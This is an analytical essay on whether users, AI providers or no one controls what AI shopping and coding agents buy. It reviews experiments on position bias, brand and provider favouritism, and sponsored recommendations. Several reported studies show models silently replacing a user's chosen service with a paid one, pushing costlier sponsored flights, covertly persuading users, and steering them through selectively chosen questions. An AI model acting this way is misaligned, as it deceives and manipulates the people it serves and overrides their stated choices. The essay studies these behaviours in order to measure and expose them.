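The scores also apply only to the kind of purchase tested. Dahl criticised a well-known study of a Southern city in which respondents' choices of leaders for an unspecified project were taken as evidence that a small group ran the city. The respondents might have chosen different people for taxes, schools and new industry. Similarly, a provider might easily steer its agents' choice of watches but not of cloud computing, where the customers are engineers who write detailed specifications. A single score for all agent-directed spending would hide this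 difference.

### Five tests

Outsiders can rarely measure provider steerability directly, so they have to infer it from several kinds of evidence. The three accounts lead to different predictions on five questions.

| Test | Users keep control | A few companies gain it | No human gains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do choices follow the user or the model? | The user: the same instructions give similar results on different models. | The model: results differ between providers despite the same instructions. | The model, or a habit that many models share and no user asked for. |
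| Do choices serve the provider? | Only where they also suit the user. | Yes, and they shift when the provider's commercial interests shift. | Not consistently. Some choices cost the provider money or embarrass it. |
| Can users leave? | Yes, and their purchases change when they do. | Only at a high cost. | Perhaps easily, but leaving changes little. |
| Can providers correct and stop their agents? | Yes, and users can usually do so too. | Yes, quickly and for good. | No. Corrections fail, wear off or come too late. |
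| Can company leaders choose otherwise? | Yes, but leaders who serve users badly lose them. | Yes, and they keep their position. | No. A company that holds back loses its place to one that doesn't. |

To test whether purchases depend more on the user or the model, a researcher can keep the instructions fixed and change the model, then keep the model fixed and change the instructions. If purchases depend heavily on the model, that counts against the view that users keep control, but it doesn't help decide between human disempowerment and control by a few AI companies. It is also weak evidence if the instructions were vague. If a runner asks only for a watch under $200, she leaves almost everything else open, so two models can pick different watches and both meet her request. The evidence is stronger when the models' choices differ on something about which users had stated a preference.

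Evidence about whether agents' choices serve the provider can help separate a company that has gained control from one that has lost it. The order of events matters because, for Dahl, one party has power over another only if its attempt to influence the other comes before the response. He imagined a corporate president who always secures compliance with his new policies, but whose head of sales turns out to have proposed each one to him beforehand. If agents turn to a brand the week after its maker signs a deal with the provider, that suggests the provider is steering them. If they already favoured the brand a year earlier, the deal may have been a response to that preference.

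A provider can also benefit by accident. A model may recommend its maker's products because its training data included a lot about them, and staff might be unable to remove the preference even if a regulator ordered them to. So a benefit to the provider is good evidence of control only if the provider can also stop it. The absence of a benefit is weak evidence against control, since a company may hold off on using its control while it builds a customer base.

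The optimists and those who expect a few companies to take over disagree mainly about whether users can leave. Switching rates alone are easy to misread, because the new agent may buy the same things as the old one. An observer therefore also needs to record what users buy after they switch.

People can also leave collectively. A million runners who can't individually get a different watch might still get one through a consumer law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper reserves the term for cases where people have lost both their influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to restore it.

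If providers could reliably correct and stop their agents, that would count against the account in which no human gains control. It would not decide between the other two, because a provider needs the same skills to fix an agent for its users as to turn it against them. Failures are more informative, but one is not enough, because all software has faults and Chin and colleagues accept that nobody ever has absolute control. The useful details are how long the provider took to notice a problem, whether the correction worked on agents already in use, and whether the problem came back.

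The question about company leaders arises because a party may control one kind of goal without controlling another. Chin and colleagues distinguish long-term strategic goals from the operational goals that serve them. A chief executive might be able to change how the shopping agent ranks watches with one message to her staff, yet be unable to withdraw the agent because customers and investors would move to a rival that kept its own. If every provider were in that position, each would control its own agents, but no company could decide how much of their decision-making people hand over to agents.

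Stead and Hobbs give a reason to expect company leaders to gain freedom, since loyal AI systems could spare them from having to win over a board and senior executives. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to narrow what any firm can choose. Both could be right, and a leader would then face less opposition inside her company but have fewer options outside it. Her own account of how constrained she is would be poor evidence, because "our rivals leave us no choice" is a convenient excuse. We would learn more from seeing whether a company's position held or collapsed after it gave up something valuable.

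The answers may not all support the same account. If agents serve their provider, respond to its corrections and keep users from leaving, while no leading company can risk slowing down, then a few companies control what agents buy, but nobody controls how much agents decide. Neither account alone would fully describe that situation.

### What the tests can miss

Ordinary data don't show power that a provider has never used. In all three invented worlds, 50 people in every thousand get the target watch when nobody sets a target, and sales records from normal business show only this rate. In those records, a provider that could shift 600 purchases but has never tried looks the same as one that could shift at most a few.

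Someone without power can also appear to have it. Dahl helped to rank 34 US senators by their influence over the Senate between 1946 and 1954. No systematic record existed of what each senator had done before a vote, so the researchers used the votes themselves. A senator who only guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would top the ranking even though the Senate controlled him. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Similarly, if a provider published a monthly list of recommended watches based on what its agents were already buying, the agents would appear to follow the list.

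Comparing what happens when the provider acts with what happens when it doesn't would help separate the accounts, but outsiders mostly can't arrange that comparison. They can pose as users, vary the instructions, and give different models the same shopping task. With developer access, they can also build a shopping agent and write its business instructions, which imitates a firm that uses the model but not the one that trained it. Retraining the model or changing the provider's own product rankings requires the provider's cooperation.

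Outsiders can look for occasions when a provider changed something for its own reasons, such as ending a partnership or announcing a fix. These are imperfect experiments, because a new model version may arrive in the same week or sellers may change their prices. Providers could publish their own results, but a company would want to show that it can barely steer its agents if it faced a competition inquiry, and that it can steer them perfectly if it faced a safety inquiry. Dahl faced a similar shortage of data and concluded that researchers may have to use defective measures, but that with a clear definition they can at least see how those measures are defective.

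High user steerability can be misleading because it measures how well agents follow users' wishes, not where those wishes came from. If a year of suggestions from her agent has taught the runner to want a particular brand, she will ask for it and get it, and her purchase will count as evidence that she is in control. Chin and colleagues treat setting goals as part of control for a related reason, and one of their examples of AI disrupting it is recommender systems that radicalise people on social media. Comparing what people ask for before and after they start using an agent would give some warning of this, although tastes also change for ordinary reasons.

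Finally, each result describes only the time of the test. Chin and colleagues note that a system with enough capacity today may not have enough tomorrow, because its surroundings change. A provider might steer its agents well until sellers learn to write descriptions that attract the agents, and then steer them badly even though the model hasn't changed. Users may also find it easy to leave an agent in the first month but hard after five years. Researchers would have to repeat the tests with the same requests at regular intervals, starting early enough to record how much control users had before most of them delegated their shopping.

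## Do an agent's choices depend on whose model it runs on?

In 2025 a research team used ACES, a testing framework built around a mock online shop, to give three companies' models the same shopping requests. The shop's products included fitness watches.

### Eight watches on a page

The shop displayed eight products at a time, in two rows of four. The team took them from Amazon listings in eight categories, from staplers to washing machines. An agent received a screenshot of the page, chose one product and put it in the cart. In the prompt, the team told the agent that the shopper had no particular requirements and that it should use its best judgement about what would suit a typical person.

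The team first ran each category 1,000 times per model, changing only the order of the products. An agent that chose at random would have bought each watch 12.5% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose one watch 45% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. Agents often mostly bought a few products and never bought some others.

The request was identical each time, so the 20-point gap comes from the models. To find out what influenced their choices, the team generated 500 random scenarios per category, varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges, such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement). Positions and badges were assigned at random, so better watches were no more likely to get the top row or a badge.

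The team analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of how someone picks one option from several. It gives each product a score, *U*, that adds up the effects of its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for whatever else makes the product attractive. The chance that the agent buys product *j* is then:

*P*(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + exp(*U*₂) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

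Being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of selection by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These odds ratios are the exponentials of the estimated effects, which were 1.224, 1.045 and 0.344 respectively.

A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 3.4 raises the chance to about 27%. The table shows how several changes would affect a product that started at 10% if the other seven products stayed the same.

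| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gains the "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gains 0.1 of a star in its rating | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Gains the "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products and were less likely to choose sponsored ones, but they differed in how strongly each factor affected their choices. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller whose product moved up to the top row could roughly double its price and sell as much as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move would offset a price rise of only 17%.

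GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Position still mattered when the team replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, so these preferences don't come only from a fault in how agents read web pages.

### Models from the same company differ too

One company's models can differ from each other as much as the three companies' models in the table do, so the table is not a reliable comparison of the companies. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with ABxLab, software that alters a web page before an agent sees it. Each agent compared two similar products in separate browser tabs and put one in the cart.

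GPT-4.1 Nano, a small version of GPT-4.1, almost always bought whichever product it saw first. Showing it a product first made it 89 percentage points more likely to buy that product. For the full GPT-4.1, the effect was 8 points and could have been chance. The researchers also added persuasive lines such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of two products with the same price and rating. These lines moved GPT-5's choices by 53 points on average, GPT-5 Mini's by 25 and GPT-5 Nano's by 12. If a provider sent some shopping requests to a smaller model to save money, it could change what its users bought without favoring any product itself.

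Cherep and colleagues also asked 30 people to make the same kind of choice. People were 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it had a higher rating, 9 points more likely if it had a lower price and 10 points more likely if it came with a persuasive line. Only the effect of the persuasive line was clearly larger than chance would explain. For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating made the model more than 30 points more likely to choose a product.

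An agent can reasonably buy the better-rated of two similar products when the user has expressed no preference, but it matters if nearly every agent does so. People care about different things, so some will still buy a watch with a slightly lower rating. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) suggests that agents' demand may be more uniform than people's, because models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data, and their makers use overlapping data and similar methods. A small difference in ratings could then decide which product gets most of the sales in a market.

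### What users can settle by asking

These results mainly describe defaults, because the agents had no preferences to follow. The ACES team also tested explicit instructions that only one product on each page met, such as a fitness watch for no more than $25, a pink mousepad, or toothpaste from a named brand. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no errors. Claude Sonnet 4 made none on budget or brand and chose the wrong colour 3.8% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. On requests like these, whose model the agent ran on made almost no difference.

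Agents were less reliable when they had to notice on their own that one product was slightly better. When one of eight otherwise identical products was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 15% of the time. Some agents overlooked the difference, while others noticed that a product was better or cheaper but dismissed the advantage, for instance by attributing a low price to a display error.

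Even a loosely worded preference had a large effect. Under the ordinary prompt, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of being chosen by about 20%. When agents were told that the user was price sensitive, the same cut raised the odds by 81% for Claude Sonnet 4, 101% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 165% for GPT-4.1. The "Overall Pick" badge then lost nearly all its effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

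Cherep and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. The persuasive lines then lost almost all their effect. They compare stated preferences to switches. An agent that learned of one priority tended to pursue it at the expense of everything else. A runner who mentions a tight budget might therefore get the cheapest watch on the page, even if she would have paid $5 more for a much better one.

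Telling agents to ignore a product's position worked less well. When the ACES team tried this, the top-row odds ratio fell from 3.5 to 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.9 to 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures come from a second round of tests, so the starting values differ a little from those above. Most users wouldn't think to give this instruction, because they never see the page.

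Users could reduce the influence of such habits by telling their agents more about themselves, but a seller may then be able to work out how much they would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had agents discuss wireless headphones with a seller's agent. Some received a description of their customer, such as a consultant who travels often, that didn't mention a budget. A separate AI model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. Its estimates averaged $88 for customers the researchers had designed to pay up to $50, and $510 for those designed to pay up to $500.

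Agents that knew only a confidential budget revealed much less. They asked general questions whatever the budget was, and the average guesses ranged only from $111 to $222. The description helped the agent shop as its customer would have, which revealed to the seller what the customer could afford. Removing personal details from the conversation afterwards barely helped, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still revealed this.

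These experiments support the view that users keep control over whatever they specify. They provide weaker evidence that users control the rest, and people delegate shopping partly to avoid specifying everything.

### A habit that several models share

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings, reviews and ingredients. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had made-up brand names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

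This apparently complete monopoly depended on the products having no other differences. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications, it won about 97% of the time. Even with the smallest rating advantage that Chu and Hou tested, it won 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. In their broadest analysis, of 14,395 trials, ratings, prices and reviews accounted for 82% of the variation in how the models ranked products, while brand accounted for about 1%.

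When models from three rival companies share a preference, it is unlikely to be one company's commercial policy. It more probably comes from the text they were all trained on, which often mentions CeraVe but never mentions an invented brand. The famous brand gains sales without controlling any of the models. The advantage seems modest, though, since real products are rarely identical.

### Sellers learn what agents like

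Sellers can exploit these habits. In the ACES study, GPT-4.1 rewrote one product's description to appeal to shopping agents, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

The results behind these averages vary widely. Three-quarters of the tests showed no clear change, while one rewritten mousepad description gained 22 points with GPT-4.1. The same description gained 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the 2-point gain could have been chance. A seller would therefore need to know which model its customers' agents ran on. The tests also let only one seller rewrite its description, and only once, so they don't show what happens when every seller does.

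Chu and Hou did test that, using invented clinical evidence. When one unknown skincare brand claimed such evidence, it usually beat the famous brand, whose share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine unknown brands made similar claims, the famous brand's share recovered to 94%. Each unknown brand had a reason to make the claim whatever the others did, but none gained much once they all made it.

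Businesses that let agents buy software may have the same problem. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how five models chose between software tools. Every model chose listings full of sales language more than half the time, with Claude 18 points above an even split and DeepSeek 45 points above. Claims that an agent could have checked had no extra effect.

In these cases, whoever writes the most effective description gets some of the influence over purchases. The sellers are human-run businesses, but there are many of them and they compete, so this isn't the concentration of control that the Open Markets Institute expects. A shop that all the sellers have to use is in a stronger position.

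### What the shop could do with the top row

If agents favour products at the top of the page, those positions are valuable and the shop can sell them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) describes a simulated market with one shop, six sellers and one AI agent that bought for consumers. Over 20,000 rounds, the sellers learned by trial and error how aggressively to word their descriptions and how much to bid for a prominent position. The shop learned how much to weigh quality against the sellers' bids when ranking products, and where to place its endorsements.

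Affonso measured consumers' gain as the quality of the product they received minus its price. It fell by 27% when only the shop learned, and by 37% when both the shop and the sellers did. When the sellers learned but the shop kept ranking by quality, consumers' gain rose by almost 10%, because better sellers earned more per sale and could afford more promotion. Sellers' tactics still left consumers better off when bids determined two-thirds of the ranking, and harmed them only when bids determined all of it.

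Nobody in this market had to conspire. The shop found that selling positions made money. It never communicated with the sellers, and neither needed to know that the agent favored the top of the page.

However, the agent in the simulation was a formula, not an AI model, and Affonso based some of its settings on ACES. The formula made position eight to ten times as important as differences in quality and price. Affonso derived this from the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the page 77% of the time, and treated the other two models as similar. The ACES estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash implies that it would choose from the top half only about 59% of the time if the products were identical. In Chu and Hou's trials, position explained less than a tenth as much of the variation in rankings as the products' ratings, prices and reviews did.

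Other evidence on position is mixed. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that appearing first was worth at most 3.2% of the price of a pair of headphones for models that were sensitive to price, but more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which were mostly insensitive to it. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models chose almost evenly from all positions in a randomly ordered list, and people showed a stronger position bias than the models.

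The size of the bias may also be hard to measure, even for a single model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined older experiments in which models chose between two texts. In one of them, GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day. Many of the models in these studies are small or old, so the results can't show how strongly the agents on sale in late 2026 favour options at the top of a page.

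This uncertainty matters a great deal for Affonso's result, because when the simulated agent judged products only on quality and price, the extra harm from the shop and the sellers learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. A provider that fixed its agent's position bias would remove much of the value of the positions the shop sells.

A more detailed simulation found better results for consumers. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026), language models played the renters, their assistants and the sellers in a car rental market. After sellers had adapted, renters with assistants still kept about two-thirds of what they had gained. They paid less, and the share of days on which they failed to get a car fell from 14.8% to 0.2%. The assistants cost sellers $4.30 in fees per rental, and sellers recovered only about $0.55 of that by adapting. The two results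 may differ largely because Affonso's shop could sell its ranking to the highest bidder, whereas these sellers raised their advertised prices, which an assistant can compare.

### What a model update changes

While the ACES team was working, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished model and withdrew the preview. The team repeated some of its tests with the same products. The preview had been slightly less likely to choose a product in the top row, but the finished model was clearly more likely to. The estimated effect of the top row rose from −0.071 to 0.586, or from an odds ratio of 0.93 to 1.8.

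The agent also bought different products. The office lamp and toilet paper it chose most often changed. The Fitbit Versa watch's share of purchases in its category fell by 25 percentage points, and a Kenmore washing machine's share fell by 26. The sellers hadn't changed anything, and the shoppers' request was the same.

Agents can also change without a new version. Between August and September 2025, the top-row odds ratio for the finished Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 1.4 to 1.9 under the same model name, while the ratios for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

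If a million runners each let an agent buy a $180 watch, a drop of 25 percentage points in one watch's share would reduce its sales by $45 million. By Dahl's measure, the provider has power over those purchases, because releasing the new model changes them. But control requires a goal, and nothing in the ACES results shows that Google wanted to sell fewer Fitbit Versas or more of a particular lamp. Google owns Fitbit, so it would be odd for it to want fewer Versa sales, although some of the buyers may have moved to another Fitbit.

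A company could release an AI model for a hidden purpose, such as influencing regulation. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) simulated bargaining games in which a regulator chose the rules after seeing which AI models the players could use. In some of them, releasing a new model led the regulator to choose rules that favoured the side behind the release, even though nobody ended up using the model. The simulations don't show that any company has released a model for this reason.

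The ACES results can't show whether Google's staff measured the shift before the release. A company that tunes its model to write better code might also change which watch the model recommends without anyone noticing. To tell such an accident from a deliberate change, an outsider would need to know what the company tested before the release and whether its staff could have kept the old pattern of purchases.

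## Do agents favour the companies that make them?

If companies are steering their agents, the agents should tend to choose whatever earns those companies money. Cloud services are a better place to look for this than fitness watches, which most AI companies don't sell (Google, which owns Fitbit, is an exception). Google, Amazon and Alibaba all make AI models and also sell programmers services such as storage and speech recognition. Microsoft also sells such services and has close ties to OpenAI. A programmer who asks a model for code often lets it pick the service, and the programmer's employer then pays for it.

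### Models from rival companies choose Google and Amazon

In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 17,014 coding requests across 30 scenarios, such as sending email or turning speech into text. The six kinds of task were writing new code, debugging, translating code into Java, adding tests, adding a function and removing dead code. Only requests for new code left the choice of service open, because in the other five tasks the user's code already used a particular service.

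The models relied on a few providers when they wrote new code. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider gets the same number of uses and approaches 1 when one provider gets nearly all of them. The median was 0.80. Google was the most common first choice, in 27% to 43% of scenarios, partly because it offers suitable services in 28 of the 30 scenarios.

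In the 15 scenarios where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all compete, most models favoured Amazon. Google's own model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, favoured Google in eight of the 15, which is consistent with Google steering customers to itself. But Meta's Llama 3.1 also favoured Google over Amazon, and DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its answers about speech recognition. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek has an obvious reason to send customers to Google. The models, including OpenAI's, rarely chose Microsoft, although OpenAI would have had more reason to promote Microsoft than Amazon or Google.

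The most likely source of this preference is shared training text, as with the famous skincare brand. But the preference doesn't simply follow sales. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and its service appeared in more than 30% of the code for cloud hosting, while Microsoft had 23% of the market and its service appeared in only 2% of the code. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the way training data was collected and processed also contributed, but they had no access to that data.

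Sometimes the models replaced a service that the user had chosen. One of the researchers asked Gemini to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool, and Gemini rewrote it to use Google's paid service. The seven models made such swaps in 2% of 571,057 answers. Google's services were the most common replacement, at 14.9% of swaps, and Microsoft's were removed most often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest swap rate, at 3.9%, although Anthropic sells no rival speech or storage service. When Zhang and colleagues showed people the altered code, 87% missed the swap and would have accepted it.

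Users could prevent most swaps by telling the model to keep the service they had named. On a set of requests that included many known to cause swaps, this instruction cut the swap rate by about 20 percentage points on average. Asking for a fair and objective answer raised the rate for all seven models.

### The extra lean toward a model's own provider

A general preference for Google could hide a smaller lean by each model toward its own maker. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, separated the two with a subtraction:

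lean = (share of a model's answers that use its own provider's services) − (share of unaffiliated models' answers that use the same services)

Catal and colleagues tested ten affiliated models in 20 scenarios where several providers offered comparable services. They counted OpenAI's models as affiliated with Microsoft's services as well as OpenAI's own. The unaffiliated models came from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which sold none of the services in the test. Gemini's lean towards Google is zero if it chooses Google as often as the unaffiliated models do, even if they all choose Google often. The lean is averaged over the 20 scenarios.

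Each model answered single requests for code. The models that could work as agents also built ten-file projects. The table shows the lean towards the model's maker, in percentage points, for the three models with the largest effects.

| Model | Affiliated provider | Single requests | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
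| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |

In a scenario about passing messages between programs, Amazon's model wrote code for Amazon's service, and every other model wrote code for Google's. On single requests, six of the ten affiliated models favoured their own provider by a statistically clear margin. Seven of the ten also worked as agents, and all seven favoured their own provider in that role, six of them clearly more than on single requests.

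An early choice also tended to carry over to later files in a project. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file in 75.6% of its projects. In those projects, Google accounted for 90.3% of the service choices in four later files that did unrelated jobs, such as translating text. This can be innocent, because a firm that already has an account with one cloud company saves trouble by using it again. But the firm would then have more code to rewrite if it wanted to leave.

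These results are the best evidence here that models favour their providers, and they fit steering better than Zhang and colleagues' results do. The fit is imperfect, because on single requests Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google slightly less often than the unaffiliated models did, while the cheaper Gemini model chose it much more often. A company policy of promoting Google's cloud should have affected both.

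Listing the alternatives also had mixed effects. When Catal and colleagues showed Nova Pro documented options from several providers, its lean towards Amazon's services as an agent fell from 51.0 points to 10.6. This suggests it had favoured those services mostly because its training made them the easiest to produce. But the same list raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's lean from 13.1 points to 19.6.

Google's engineers presumably have plenty of good code that uses Google's services, and they could put it in the training data just because it is good. Catal and colleagues say their results are not evidence of intent or of any particular mechanism.

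### What happens when a model gets a different name

If a model learned to favour its maker in training, giving it a false name should make little difference. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They showed models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of words like "love" and "war", and asked them to write one of the names next to each word. A model with no preference would favour its own name in about 50% of its answers. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Claude in 90% of its answers and over Gemini in 98%.

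When the researchers reached GPT-4o through its developer interface, these figures fell to 51% and 53%. The website gives the model hidden instructions that begin by identifying it as ChatGPT, but the developer interface doesn't. Adding that line restored the preference, to 91% over Claude and 94% over Gemini. When the line instead identified GPT-4o as Gemini, the model favoured GPT in only 0.2% of answers.

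Models' preferences between companies also depended on which model they were told they were. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its answers when Lehr and colleagues told it that it was ChatGPT, and in 10% when they told it that it was Gemini. The researchers then invented a model, Kingo, and a company that made it, Ramp AI. Models told that they were Kingo favoured Ramp AI, though they could not have learned anything about it in training.

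GPT-4o's preference followed whatever name was in the instructions, so OpenAI may never have trained it to like OpenAI in particular. Whoever writes the instructions can choose the name. If a retailer builds a shopping assistant on GPT-4o and gives it the retailer's name, the assistant might well favour the retailer instead. The bias would then be an accident of training that any business using the model could use to its advantage.

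Word lists are only indirect evidence about purchases, and the effect shrank when the questions became more practical. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate security software on a seven-point scale. Under its own name, it gave 5.74 to a product built on GPT and 5.62 to the same product built on Gemini. Under the name Gemini, it gave the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. Differences this small would decide a purchase only between products that were otherwise nearly equal.

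The effect may not carry over to every task either. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok scored plans for defending computer networks, some of which carried another model's name. Putting the scoring model's own name on a plan changed its score by 0.0 on average across 108 comparisons. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) did find that four models gave higher ratings to replies to customer complaints when a model from their own family had written them, though the effect was weakest for GPT-5. But a preference for their own style of writing doesn't necessarily mean that models favour their makers' products.

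### Instructions that name a sponsor

A company that wants to steer an agent can write its wishes into the instructions instead of relying on such habits. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions encouraged, but didn't order, the model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar flight at roughly half the price.

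Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsors at random in every trial, so a preference for particular airlines can't explain these figures. The models recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

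To see whether a larger commission made the models push harder, Wu and colleagues varied it between 1%, 10% and 20% of the ticket price and modelled the recommendations like this:

*P*(sponsored) = σ[α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ]

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored flight and the other flight, *w* is the customer's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. α is the baseline lean toward the sponsor, while β and γ measure how strongly the customer's extra cost and the site's commission affected a model's recommendation. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but their response to the commission was much less consistent. A human salesperson would probably try harder for a 20% commission than for 1%, but the suggestion alone seems to have been enough for many of the models. Wu and colleagues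 caution that models that already recommended the sponsor very often had little room to recommend it more.

Most models at least partly followed a new instruction about whose interests to serve. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were exceptions. Telling them to consider only the customer often raised their rate of sponsored recommendations above 90%, an effect called negative steerability. A booking site that wanted these models to stop favouring sponsors couldn't have relied on that instruction. Without extended reasoning, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended sponsors less often whichever instruction it was given.

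Customers using chat could avoid most sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on ten models whose weights are public and two older OpenAI models. Asking for the table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the public models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. However, a runner whose agent buys her watch under a spending cap wouldn't see the table and might not think to ask for one.

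Maier and colleagues also showed how easily such measurements can go wrong. In their first attempt, the AI model that classified the answers ran out of space before giving a result, and they measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7% instead of the roughly 65% they had expected for a comparable model.

The flight tests measured what models recommend, and customers might ignore a bad recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so people choosing by chance would have picked a sponsored one 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a model from one of five companies.

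| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a chatbot, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The labels helped people spot the promotion but had no statistically significant effect on what they chose. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, so a company that steers people secretly may lose some influence.

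This experiment comes close to measuring provider steerability directly. The instruction to persuade raised the sponsored books' share by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot, a steerability of about 0.34, even though a person made every final choice. The five companies' models did not differ clearly from one another. The effect came from the instruction, which the provider writes in products like ChatGPT or Gemini.

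An assistant could also steer its user through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this possibility in simulated shopping conversations. Suppose a sponsored watch has an excellent battery and a poor record on privacy. The agent asks the runner whether battery life matters to her, and she truthfully says yes, but it never asks about the privacy of her heart-rate data. A separate program then ranks the watches correctly according to her answers, with no information about the sponsor, and picks the wrong watch for her. An auditor who checked only the ranking would find nothing wrong. The simulation shows that this could happen, but not that any company does it.

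### Where the money comes from

A company's incentive to steer buyers depends on how it earns money. If a fee like the one on Instant Checkout sales is a percentage of the price, the company earns more by recommending more expensive products and shops that have agreed to pay the fee. For example, a 4% fee would bring in $7.20 on a $180 watch and $4 on a $100 watch. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases, so it has no such incentive there.

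Advertising could give OpenAI a different incentive. On 16 January 2026, the company announced that it would test adverts in the United States for people on ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month plans, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). It promised to label the adverts clearly and keep them separate from the answers. Maier and colleagues cite reports that annualised revenue from the test reached about $100 million within six weeks. The runner pays for ChatGPT Pro, so the test would not have included her. Google had already brought adverts to AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and extended them to eleven more countries by December.

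In May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* reviewed what the companies officially said about advertising in their assistants. They generally described clearly labelled adverts, which Google and Microsoft drew from their existing advertising campaigns. The review found no official description of paid adverts inside the Gemini app, Grok or DeepSeek. According to the published terms, the companies that do describe adverts sell advertising space beside an answer, not influence over their agents' choices. In the flight test, sponsorship influenced the answer itself.

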